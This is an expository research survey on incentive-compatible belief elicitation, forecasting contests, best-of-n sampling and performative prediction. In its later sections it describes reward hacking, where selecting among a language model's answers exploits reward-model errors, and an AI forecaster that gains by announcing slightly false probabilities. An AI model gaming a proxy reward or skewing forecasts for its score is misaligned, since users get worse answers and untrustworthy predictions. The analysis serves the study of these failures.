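Changing the formula cannot increase the penalty for small misreports at every belief either. Under the binarized rule, an honest forecaster with belief p wins with probability 1 − p + p², and the slope of this curve rises from −1 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. No rule that rewards forecasters with chances of a single prize can have slopes outside that range, so the total curvature over all beliefs is at most 2. The curvature at each belief determines how much a small misreport lowers the chance of winning. The binarized rule spreads the maximum total evenly, so any other rule must penalize small misreports less at some belief, as Healy shows.

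### Reports with and without the numbers

To find out whether people report honestly, an experimenter has to know what they believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, therefore told participants the probability they would be asked to report. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned that the computer would select the red one with a chance of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten. They then reported how likely the red urn was to be selected. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment, over ten rounds, with prizes of $8. All participants read in the instructions that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning.

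One group also read how the rule worked, saw their chance of winning under each urn as they moved a slider, and got feedback after each round. They gave a false report 41.5% of the time, although they only had to repeat a number on the screen to report truthfully. Their false reports were off by about 17 points on average, and 85% of the students gave at least one. A second group saw none of these numbers and gave false reports 21.7% of the time.

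The other versions varied how much people learned about the incentives. The last three columns below give percentages of all reports in the rounds where the correct answer was not 50%.

| What participants saw | False, all rounds | False | Towards 50% | Towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full information and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
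| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback only, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback only, last two rounds | 34.1% | 40.5% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

When the correct answer was 50%, full information made almost no difference to the share of false reports, which was 24.6% with it and 23.8% without any details. The extra false reports came when the correct answer was not 50%, and most of them were shifted towards 50%.

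Danz and colleagues call a rule behaviourally incentive compatible if people respond to it as the theory predicts, and they propose two minimum conditions. Telling people about the incentives should make their reports more honest, and most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule failed the first condition in the urn experiment. To test the second, the researchers offered 162 participants the rule's pairs of lotteries without mentioning beliefs or reports. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red lottery had a 20% chance of counting, about 51% chose a pair too close to even and 20% chose one too close to the nearer extreme. These participants may have done worse than people in the urn experiment because they had no advice about which choice was best.

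In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) later reviewed experiments of both types. They conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs fail, and that their incentives discourage honesty.

These distortions can change a study's conclusions. In their 2022 paper, the same researchers repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people do sums and say how likely they are to come first in a group of four. When participants weren't given details of the incentives, women's stated chance of coming first was 15 points below that of men with similar performance. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, so a researcher using those reports would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident. Collecting more reports would not have corrected this,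 because the errors were in the same direction.

### Why the incentives made reports worse

One explanation is that the incentives are too flat. People who see the numbers learn that a false report costs them almost nothing, while people who don't see them have only the advice to be accurate. Flatness probably contributes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a 10-point misreport costs one percentage point whether the true probability is 50% or 80%. Flatness alone therefore doesn't predict that errors will be concentrated at off-centre probabilities, or in which direction they will go.

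Hedging predicts the direction of the misreports. Someone who reports 70% instead of 80% for the red urn gives up 5 points of winning chance if the red urn comes up and gains 15 points if the blue one does. This slightly lowers the overall chance of winning, because the red urn is four times as likely, but it appeals to a person who wants a decent chance in either case. One student reported 50% at first because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. At 50% the two chances are already equal, so a hedger has no reason to move. Risk aversion probably doesn't explain the hedging, because the students' choices in a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict their misreports.

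People may also fail to combine the lotteries. Someone who compares a gain of 15 points with a loss of 5 without weighting them by the chance of each urn will think the false report is better. When the calculator did this weighting for them, false reports at off-centre probabilities fell from 52.8% to 39.8%, and the pull towards the centre disappeared. People who preferred to hedge would have had no reason to stop, so some of the apparent hedging was probably a mistake.

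Danz and colleagues estimate from the differences between groups that 38% of the off-centre false reports came from the task itself, 25% from failure to combine the lotteries and 37% from other features of the incentives. The 25% may be too low. The calculator seemed to help mainly students who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, so other students may still have failed to combine the lotteries.

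The feedback group fits this pattern less well. These students began with no details of the incentives and learned their chance of winning only after each round. By the end they were misreporting off-centre probabilities twice as often as at the start, but most of those misreports had moved towards the nearer extreme, which is the opposite of hedging. The students may have wanted the higher chance of winning that a more extreme report gives when the likelier urn comes up. Information about incentives may therefore distort reports in more than one direction, though the numbers are small.

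### How far the result extends

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in a *Replication Report*, re-analysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. They used no new participants, so their result supports the original calculations but cannot show whether the effect would recur. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered an experiment to test this but recruited only 8 of the planned 140 participants.

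Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, got quite different results with new participants. When the correct answer was 60%, 96.6% of individuals who were shown the binarized rule's incentives reported it, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no details. When the answer was 50%, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7%. The participants also answered questions in pairs, using a chat window, so the researchers could look for deliberate manipulation. Only 8 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule ever gave an answer that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat.

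Answers of 50% and 60% are a weak test of a pull towards 50%, which was strongest in Pittsburgh at 20% and 80%. The screens also differed, since the Pittsburgh students moved a slider and saw payment figures change beside it, while Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. After a further online experiment with about 100 people per version, Healy and Kagel concluded that the results depend on the interface. They ask readers not to say that the original finding fails to replicate, because they changed too many things at once.

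Healy and Kagel also tried basing the chance of winning on the unsquared distance between report and outcome, which rewards people for exaggerating to 0% or 100%. Still, 89.8% of individuals and all the pairs honestly reported 60%. People seem reluctant to lie, or don't notice that lying pays. Honest reports under an incentive-compatible rule are therefore weak evidence that the incentive produced them. This also applies to the reports from the Pittsburgh students who saw no details, and only one of those students asked afterwards how the payment worked.

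Reports can also be too close to the centre for reasons that have little to do with payment. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a central bias that they could not trace to hedging or faulty incentives. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) shows that the form of the question matters even when people see no details of the incentives. Participants who were asked how likely they were to rank first, rather than not first, in a group of four said 38% on average. Those who divided 100% among the four ranks gave first place 22%.

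Zihlmann's model treats a report as a weighted average of the person's belief and a default that splits the probability evenly among the options. The default is 50% for the first question and 25% for the second. Lowering it by 25 points lowered the reports by 16 points, so the default has a weight of about 0.64 and the underlying belief is about 17%. The raw answers to the first question make people look overconfident, but the corrected figure makes them look underconfident. The correction is valid only if the default has the same weight in both questions.

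The rule completely removes adversarial Goodhart for people who want to win and who calculate correctly, because they cannot gain by exploiting a gap between the reward and the truth. Unlike the Brier payment, it does this whatever their attitude to risk. It also avoids the extremal effect that misled the cleaning robot. For any given belief, a report closer to the truth always has a better chance of winning, so the rule ranks even false reports correctly.

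The remaining problem is that the rule gives people so little incentive near the truth that weaker influences can decide what they report. Random slips add noise, which causes regressional Goodhart, though averaging many reports reduces this. Hedging is mildly adversarial, since the hedger has an aim that the rule does not reward. Failing to combine lotteries does not fit any of the four effects well, because they describe what happens when someone optimizes the proxy, and a person who makes this mistake is optimizing something else.

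### Ranking choices honestly

People also misreport where much more than $8 is at stake. Many systems that assign students to schools or graduates to training posts use deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list of programmes and is first considered for their top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants are then considered for their next choice, where they compete on equal terms with the applicants already held there. This continues until every applicant either is held by a programme or has no choices left.

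The procedure is strategy-proof for applicants, also called dominant-strategy incentive compatible. An applicant loses nothing by listing an unlikely programme first, because if it rejects them, their second choice considers them as if they had listed it first. Leaving out the unlikely programme can only hurt. But if the applicant had a 2% chance of getting in, the omission makes no difference 98 times in 100, so they may never discover the mistake.

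Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found clear misreporting among applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. Applicants could rank a place with funding separately from the same place without it. The funding came with no conditions and the programmes did not see the rankings, yet applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher. Misreporting was more common among weaker applicants, who probably had the least chance of funding and so lost the least by misreporting.

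### Making honesty easier to recognize

In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. It compares the honest strategy with each alternative from the first point where the two would lead to different actions. Honesty is obviously dominant if, for every alternative, its worst possible result from that point is at least as good as the alternative's best. A person can check this without working through what everyone else might do.

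The sealed-bid second-price auction fails Li's test. A bidder with a value of 10 who bids 10 may lose and gain nothing, while a bid of 12 might win at a price of 1 and gain 9. Bidding 10 would also have won at that price, but to see this, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. At a price of 6, the same bidder can quit and gain nothing, or stay in and plan to quit at 10, which can't lose money, so staying is obviously right until the price reaches 10.

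Ranked lists also fail the test, since an honest list might leave an applicant with no place and a dishonest one might get them their second choice. If applicants instead take turns picking from the remaining places, choosing the best available place is obviously dominant. That design ignores the programmes' preferences among applicants unless they match the order of the turns, so it cannot always replace deferred acceptance.

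A price list offers a similar simplification for probabilities. Each of its 100 rows is a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. A person reports a probability by choosing the row at which to switch from the event to the stated chance, and the computer picks one row at random to pay. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely but switches at 70% gets the worse option if the computer picks a row in between, and gains nothing on the other rows. The person no longer has to combine the event with a second lottery, and Healy proves that honesty is best under weaker assumptions than the binarized rule needs. Holt (2026) also recommends such choice menus over further repairs to the Brier payment.

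However, the price list penalizes misreporting even less. The false report of 70% affects only a tenth of the rows and loses about 5 percentage points on average in each, so it lowers the chance of winning the prize by half a percentage point instead of one. Healy and Kagel found that the two methods performed about equally well in practice. Healy and Greg Leo later designed a list that starts at 50% and adds a third option to each row, a bet against the event. This restores the full penalty while keeping the simpler choices. By Healy's theorem, no rule that pays in chances of a single prize can impose a larger penalty at every belief.

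## Forecasting contests that pay only the best score

Outside laboratories, organizers usually rank forecasters by score and give a prize to whoever comes first, rather than paying each forecaster according to their score. The ranking may use a strictly proper scoring rule, which makes honesty the best way to get a high score on average. But a contestant needs the highest score to win the prize, and honesty may not be the best way to get it.

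Suppose two contestants forecast one event that both believe is 70% likely, and the better Brier score wins the whole prize. If the rival honestly reports 70%, a contestant who also reports 70% ties, which is worth half the prize. Any higher report, even 71%, wins outright if the event happens, which both think is 70% likely. The rival has the same incentive to exaggerate. Once both report 100%, neither can gain by changing, because a lower report wins only 30% of the time, so the organizer learns only that both think the event is more likely than not.

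In a larger contest, some contestants do better by betting on the unlikely outcome, where fewer others share the prize. If ten contestants all believe 70%, one equilibrium is for seven to report 100% and three to report 0%, which gives each a 10% chance of winning. The average report is still 70%, although nobody reported that.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

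Contestants in the lead have the opposite incentive, to forecast more cautiously. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls leading a football forecasting contest with a few games left and switching to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. The new probabilities were almost exactly the bookmakers', which the contestant in second place had been submitting throughout. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast in advance, so that nobody can react to the standings.

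A contestant who expects to be far ahead can gain by hedging. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of ten independent events is 90% likely, while the only rival reports 50% for all of them. Honest reports beat the rival if at least eight events happen, and tie if seven do. Reporting 70% wins with seven and ties with six, raising the chance of winning from 95.9% to 99.3%. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that in contests like this, adding events never produces an equilibrium in which everyone reports close to their beliefs. This contradicts a common assumption among organizers, but the gain from hedging becomes tiny as events are added. With 32 events, the honest forecaster in this example wins about 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest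 if both think they can win and are unsure enough about the outcomes and each other's reports.

### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A fixed list of events has finitely many possible outcomes, so a contestant's report can produce only finitely many patterns of winning and losing. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some of them must produce the same pattern and be equally good.

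Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. Let S be 1 minus a contestant's Brier score. In a contest with n people and one event, contestant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − the average S of the others).

When one contestant's chance of winning rises, the others' chances fall by the same total amount, so the chances always add up to 1. Contestants can't influence each other's scores, so they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected scores, and under the Brier score they do that best by reporting honestly. In the two-person example, matching the rival's honest 70% again gives a 50% chance of winning, but reporting 100% now lowers it to 45.5%. As with the binarized rule, attitudes to risk don't matter, because there is only one prize. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would also make the chances add up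 to 1, but it would spoil the incentive to report honestly. The total depends on the outcome, and this would pull reports towards the less likely outcome.

However, the lottery often picks someone other than the best forecaster. Since S lies between 0 and 1, even a perfect forecaster among very poor ones wins with probability at most 2/n, or 2% in a contest of 100. In that contest, a forecaster whose S is 0.05 above the others' average wins 1.05% of the time, compared with 1% in a blind draw. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible mechanism does better for a single event and two contestants.

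With many events, the organizer can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If contestants treat the events as independent, honesty remains strictly the best strategy, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as events are added, but slowly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that with n contestants, the lotteries need on the order of n log n events to find a nearly best forecaster, while picking the top score would need only on the order of log n if everyone were honest. For 100 contestants, a tolerance of 0.1 in accuracy and 95% confidence, the paper's formulas guarantee success with about 1,500 events for the top score and about 440,000 for the lotteries. These guarantees are conservative, but the Kaggle contest had the equivalent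 of only 2,278 events for 442 entrants.

The noise that the lottery adds to the choice of winner therefore removes an adversarial effect but makes the regressional effect worse. Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that chooses the winner less sensitively than a strict ranking does. It again needs only about log n events, and it guarantees that contestants never gain by reporting something far from their true beliefs. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful contest that has used either design, and think the randomness is one important reason.

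### Luck among honest contestants

Noise would still affect the scores even if every contestant were honest. Suppose 100 forecasters compete, and each one's score is the sum of skill and luck, with higher scores being better. Skill and luck are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the winner's expected score is 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Skill and luck vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner's expected skill is therefore about 1.8, while the most skilled contestant's skill averages about 2.5.

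This is a simple case of regressional Goodhart. The winner is probably less skilled than their score suggests, but the contest is still useful because their expected skill is higher than a random entrant's, which is 0. Adding entrants also raises the winner's expected skill a little. With 10,000 entrants, the winner's expected score is about 5.4 and their expected skill is about 2.7. The growth is slow because the expected maximum of N standard normal draws cannot exceed √(2 ln N), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to choosing among a model's answers.

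In contests scored on real events, the best forecasters can be unlikely to win. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 honest contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In two-person contests, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points won 78% of the time against one with a typical error of 15 points. Among all 300, however, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won.

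The best forecasters all report nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' scores vary more, and a few contestants are lucky enough to err towards what happened on most questions. If all 100 events have a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster's squared errors always add up to 25. Someone who reports 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time, so in a contest with hundreds of such people, many will beat the perfect forecaster.

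The result depends on how accurate the contestants are overall. When Aldous raised everyone's errors by 15 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though winners still came from a wide range of skill levels. The simulation also assumes that contestants err independently, while real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. Aldous cites evidence that top performers in real tournaments stayed accurate in later years, so their success cannot have been mostly luck.

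### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling is a similar contest among a language model's outputs. The model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The reward model is usually trained to imitate human judgement, so its scores contain errors. Sampling does not change the language model, so nothing in this contest responds to incentives, and any harm comes from selection alone.

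Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the early measurements with models of the GPT-3 generation. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As n grew, the true reward, meaning the large model's score, rose and then fell. It followed the curve

d(α − βd),

where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted this form to values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

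They also pointed out that the simplest regressional model cannot explain the fall. If true reward and error are independent and normal, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, as in the contest with 100 forecasters. Either the errors had a different distribution or some other Goodhart effect was present.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions. They state that as n grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The hacking threshold is their term for the value of n at which it starts to fall. Although their theorem's name includes the word "inevitability", the theorem allows the true reward to keep rising as n grows.

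Whether the true reward changes direction as n grows depends on a small part of the data. With n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the model's answers by score. A reward model can fail on these answers and still do well on ordinary tests. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) plots the average true reward against an answer's rank by score, and proves that the best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than this plot does. A single change of direction is therefore guaranteed only if the plot has a single peak, a condition missing from Khalaf and colleagues' theorem.

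### Why the tail of the error matters

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The reward model scores each answer as its true value plus an independent error. An answer with a score of 5 is either a good one with an error of 4 or a bad one with an error of 5. The chance that it is good depends on how much more common an error of 4 is than an error of 5. The table gives this chance for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error of at least 1 whose density falls as the fourth power of its size.

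| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 94% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error is much rarer than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. With exponential errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, and a score above 1 is no stronger evidence of a good answer than a score of 1. With power-law errors, an error of 50 is almost as common as one of 49, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of how good the answer is.

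El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak and strong Goodhart effects by the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items. The effect is weak if the correlation falls to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential errors gave the weak effect and power-law errors the strong one. In the power-law case, the harm began when the selected fraction fell to about the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By that rule, it is unwise to select much less than the top 14% even when the correlation between proxy and goal across all items is 0.99.

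Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for cases where selection drives the goal to its minimum. Independent errors cannot cause this. In the table, the chance of a good answer never falls below the initial 50%.

When the errors depend on the goal, selection can do worse than a random draw even without heavy tails. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer with a score of 2 has a 67% chance of being good, but one with a score of 5 has a 1.5% chance, because nearly all extreme scores come from the more variable group. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors, selection ends up at whichever level of true reward has the most variable error. Majka and El-Mhamdi found dependent normal errors to be benign, but in their model the size of the goal changes the average error and not its spread. In their heavy-tailed example,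 a lighter tail even made the goal fall faster. A designer therefore needs to know which items get the large errors as well as how large the errors are.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when wrong answers take over. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

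n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

When the means are 1 apart, n is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. Accuracy can start to fall well before that point. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 and half of the answers correct, accuracy peaks at about 30 answers per question, so a developer who stopped testing at 20 would see only improvement.

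The worst cases seem uncommon in practice, but they do occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and learned reward model and found few in which more selection hurt, all of them in code generation. In another experiment, they gave one reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked with 4 candidate answers and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. The drop largely disappeared when they masked the question but kept its place in the input, so the unfamiliar format probably caused it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure in models that control robots. In one example, as the number of candidate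 actions rose from 5 to 50, the score of the chosen action kept rising while its true value fell.

### What better statistics can recover

In the contest with 100 forecasters, applying Bayes' rule means halving every score to estimate skill. This gives the right expectation of the winner's skill, 1.8 instead of 3.5, but doesn't change who wins. No other method of choosing from the same scores would pick a more skilled winner on average.

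The correction can change the choice when luck affects some contestants' scores more than others'. Suppose one contestant scores 3 on a few questions, where luck has a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 1.5 on many questions, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected skills are 0.6 and 1.2, so the contestant with the lower score is the better choice. Likewise, with the power-law errors in the table, an answer that scores 2 is a better choice than one that scores 50.

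Asking more questions helps because it reduces luck. Doubling the number of questions, or adding a second independent contest of the same length, halves the variance of luck and raises the winner's expected skill from 1.8 to about 2.0. Quadrupling the original number raises it to 2.2, and no number of questions can raise it above 2.5. Generating more answers in best-of-n sampling doesn't have this benefit, because it adds contestants instead of measuring each one better.

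An organizer can also reduce the noise that chance outcomes add to scores. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score. Srinivasan and colleagues instead compare each forecast with an estimate built from the other contestants' forecasts, giving more weight to those who proved accurate. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted forecasters' performance on new questions better than the usual scores did. The method may also improve incentives. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that in a broad range of cases honesty would be an equilibrium if the organizer could score forecasters against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for scoring against the estimate.

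With heavy-tailed errors, averaging two measures helps less, because one enormous error still dominates the average. Taking the lower of the two scores works better. Under the power law in the table, one reward model makes an error above 10 once in 1,000 answers, but two independent models both make an error that large on the same answer only once in a million. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies but have not tested it. Reward models trained on the same judgements may share their largest errors, which combining them would not remove.

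Developers can also limit how strongly they select for high scores. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of answers with known true rewards to find the best n, the number of answers to choose from, or to tune a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. In a test where they made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the softer rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore it. Gui and colleagues use half of their labelled answers to choose a limit on n and the other half to check it. Even with labels, a sample of 100 answers per question cannot show what would happen with 1,000. Yano and colleagues avoid labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers,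 which fails if the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores.

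## Forecasts that change outcomes and scores that people can raise

Unlike the contestants' basketball forecasts in the previous section, some forecasts affect the events they describe. Researchers call these forecasts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on them, gives the example of a navigation app that names the fastest route. Enough drivers may then take that route to make it slow.

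The argument for proper scoring rules relies on the forecaster being unable to change how uncertain the event is. It fails when the forecast influences the event, because the forecaster may then accept a penalty for misreporting in order to make the event more predictable.

### A newspaper that predicts a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

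f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate once announced, so that f(p) = p. Here there are three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a forecast that remains true after they have read it. A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected reward when its effect on the event is counted. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the two come apart:

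| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best report is 100%. A forecaster who cares only about the score would announce a certain run and largely cause it.

### Why a slightly false forecast pays

The effect can occur without a panic or multiple fixed points. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.24 + 0.2p when a forecaster announces p. The only fixed point is 30%, where the expected reward (the negative of the Brier score) is −0.210. Announcing 23.3% gives a higher expected reward, −0.207, even though the chance is then 28.7%.

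| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Penalty for misreporting | Uncertainty of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |

The low forecast makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, and this gain is about twice the penalty. Some misreporting always pays in such a case. Close to a fixed point the penalty is tiny because it is a square, while the uncertainty changes in direct proportion to the report. The forecaster keeps moving away from the truth until the two balance, which happens when

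f(p) − p = f′(p) × (0.5 − p).

Here f′(p) is the forecast's influence, the change in the event's chance per unit change in the report. In the example it is 0.2, so the error is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.233), or 5.3 percentage points. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth strictly proper scoring rules. If the way forecasts affect events is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, then with probability one no optimal report is a fixed point, apart from reports that give some outcome zero probability.

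They also show that the error is at most the influence times the slope of G divided by its curvature, where G(p) is the expected score of an accurate forecast of p. For the Brier score and two outcomes, this bound is the influence times the report's distance from 50%, so an influence of 0.2 can cause an error of at most 10 percentage points. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear effects, the average error was about as large as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Forecasts had a strong influence in many of those cases, so this average doesn't show how large the error would be in ordinary forecasting.

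### Scoring rules that limit the error

Since the error depends on the slope of G relative to its curvature, a designer can reduce it by choosing a rule that keeps this ratio small. If the slope is e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k everywhere. With an influence of 0.2, setting k to 20 limits the error to one percentage point. The forecaster in the example would then announce 31.25%, and the chance would be 30.25%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with two outcomes such a rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, if they know an upper limit on the influence.

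This rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. With k at 20, a small misreport near 80% lowers the expected score about 160,000 times as much as an equal one near 20%. Training on these rewards would do little to teach a model the difference between 20% and 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every rule with this kind of guarantee, the unevenness must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also gives the forecaster a preference among fixed points. In the bank example, a rule whose stakes rise with p favours the forecast of 90%, and its mirror image favours 10%.

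With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given limit on the forecast's influence. When that influence is weak, the error shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Another approach keeps the ordinary scoring rule but changes what the forecaster optimizes. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best report when the chance it produces is held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, the forecasts that equal the chance they produce.

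Repeated retraining can find a forecast that matches the frequency it produces. The developer announces a forecast, observes how often the event happens, fits the next forecast to that frequency and repeats. In the example, the forecasts go from 23.3% to 28.7%, 29.7% and 29.9%, approaching 30%. No step rewards the forecaster for the effect of its announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues find something similar in prediction markets where each trader can barely move the price and so has little to gain from influencing the event.

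Retraining can still settle on a bad fixed point. In the bank example, it ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and at 90% if it is above. The 90% forecast is accurate and stable, but depositors would be much better off without it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Stable training achieves accuracy, but accuracy is only a proxy if the goal is a sound banking system.

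### Audits and flat pay

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the scoring rule. In one of its models, the event has an initial probability that drifts towards the expert's forecast. The example above uses an initial probability of 30% and a drift that covers a fifth of the gap. The expected audit penalty grows with the square of the misreport. If it equals the Brier penalty for the same misreport, the expert's best forecast rises from 23.3% to 27.5%. If it is ten times as large, the best forecast is 29.6%. No finite audit penalty brings the best forecast to exactly 30%, because the audit penalty is also flat near the truth.

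Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary and keeping the audits. The expert then gains nothing from a more predictable event, and any misreport carries an expected penalty, so honesty is strictly best. But the auditor has to be more likely to catch larger misreports, which requires some knowledge of the true probability. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way, and that experts may need an incentive to learn the probability.

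The standard of honesty matters here too. Chan's standard is the initial probability, which in the drift model is also the fixed point. In a second model, confident forecasts make the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because a landslide is predicted. If the initial chance of victory is 90%, announcing 90% lowers it to about 64%. The expert passes the audit even though the forecast is about 26 points too high, while a forecast of about 78% would have matched the chance of victory after the announcement.

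### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and the outbreak happens only if they don't impose it, in which case it always happens. Then every forecast is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. The forecasts affect the outbreak only through the officials' decision, so they can't change what happens under either decision. The accurate forecasts are 0% with distancing and 100% without.

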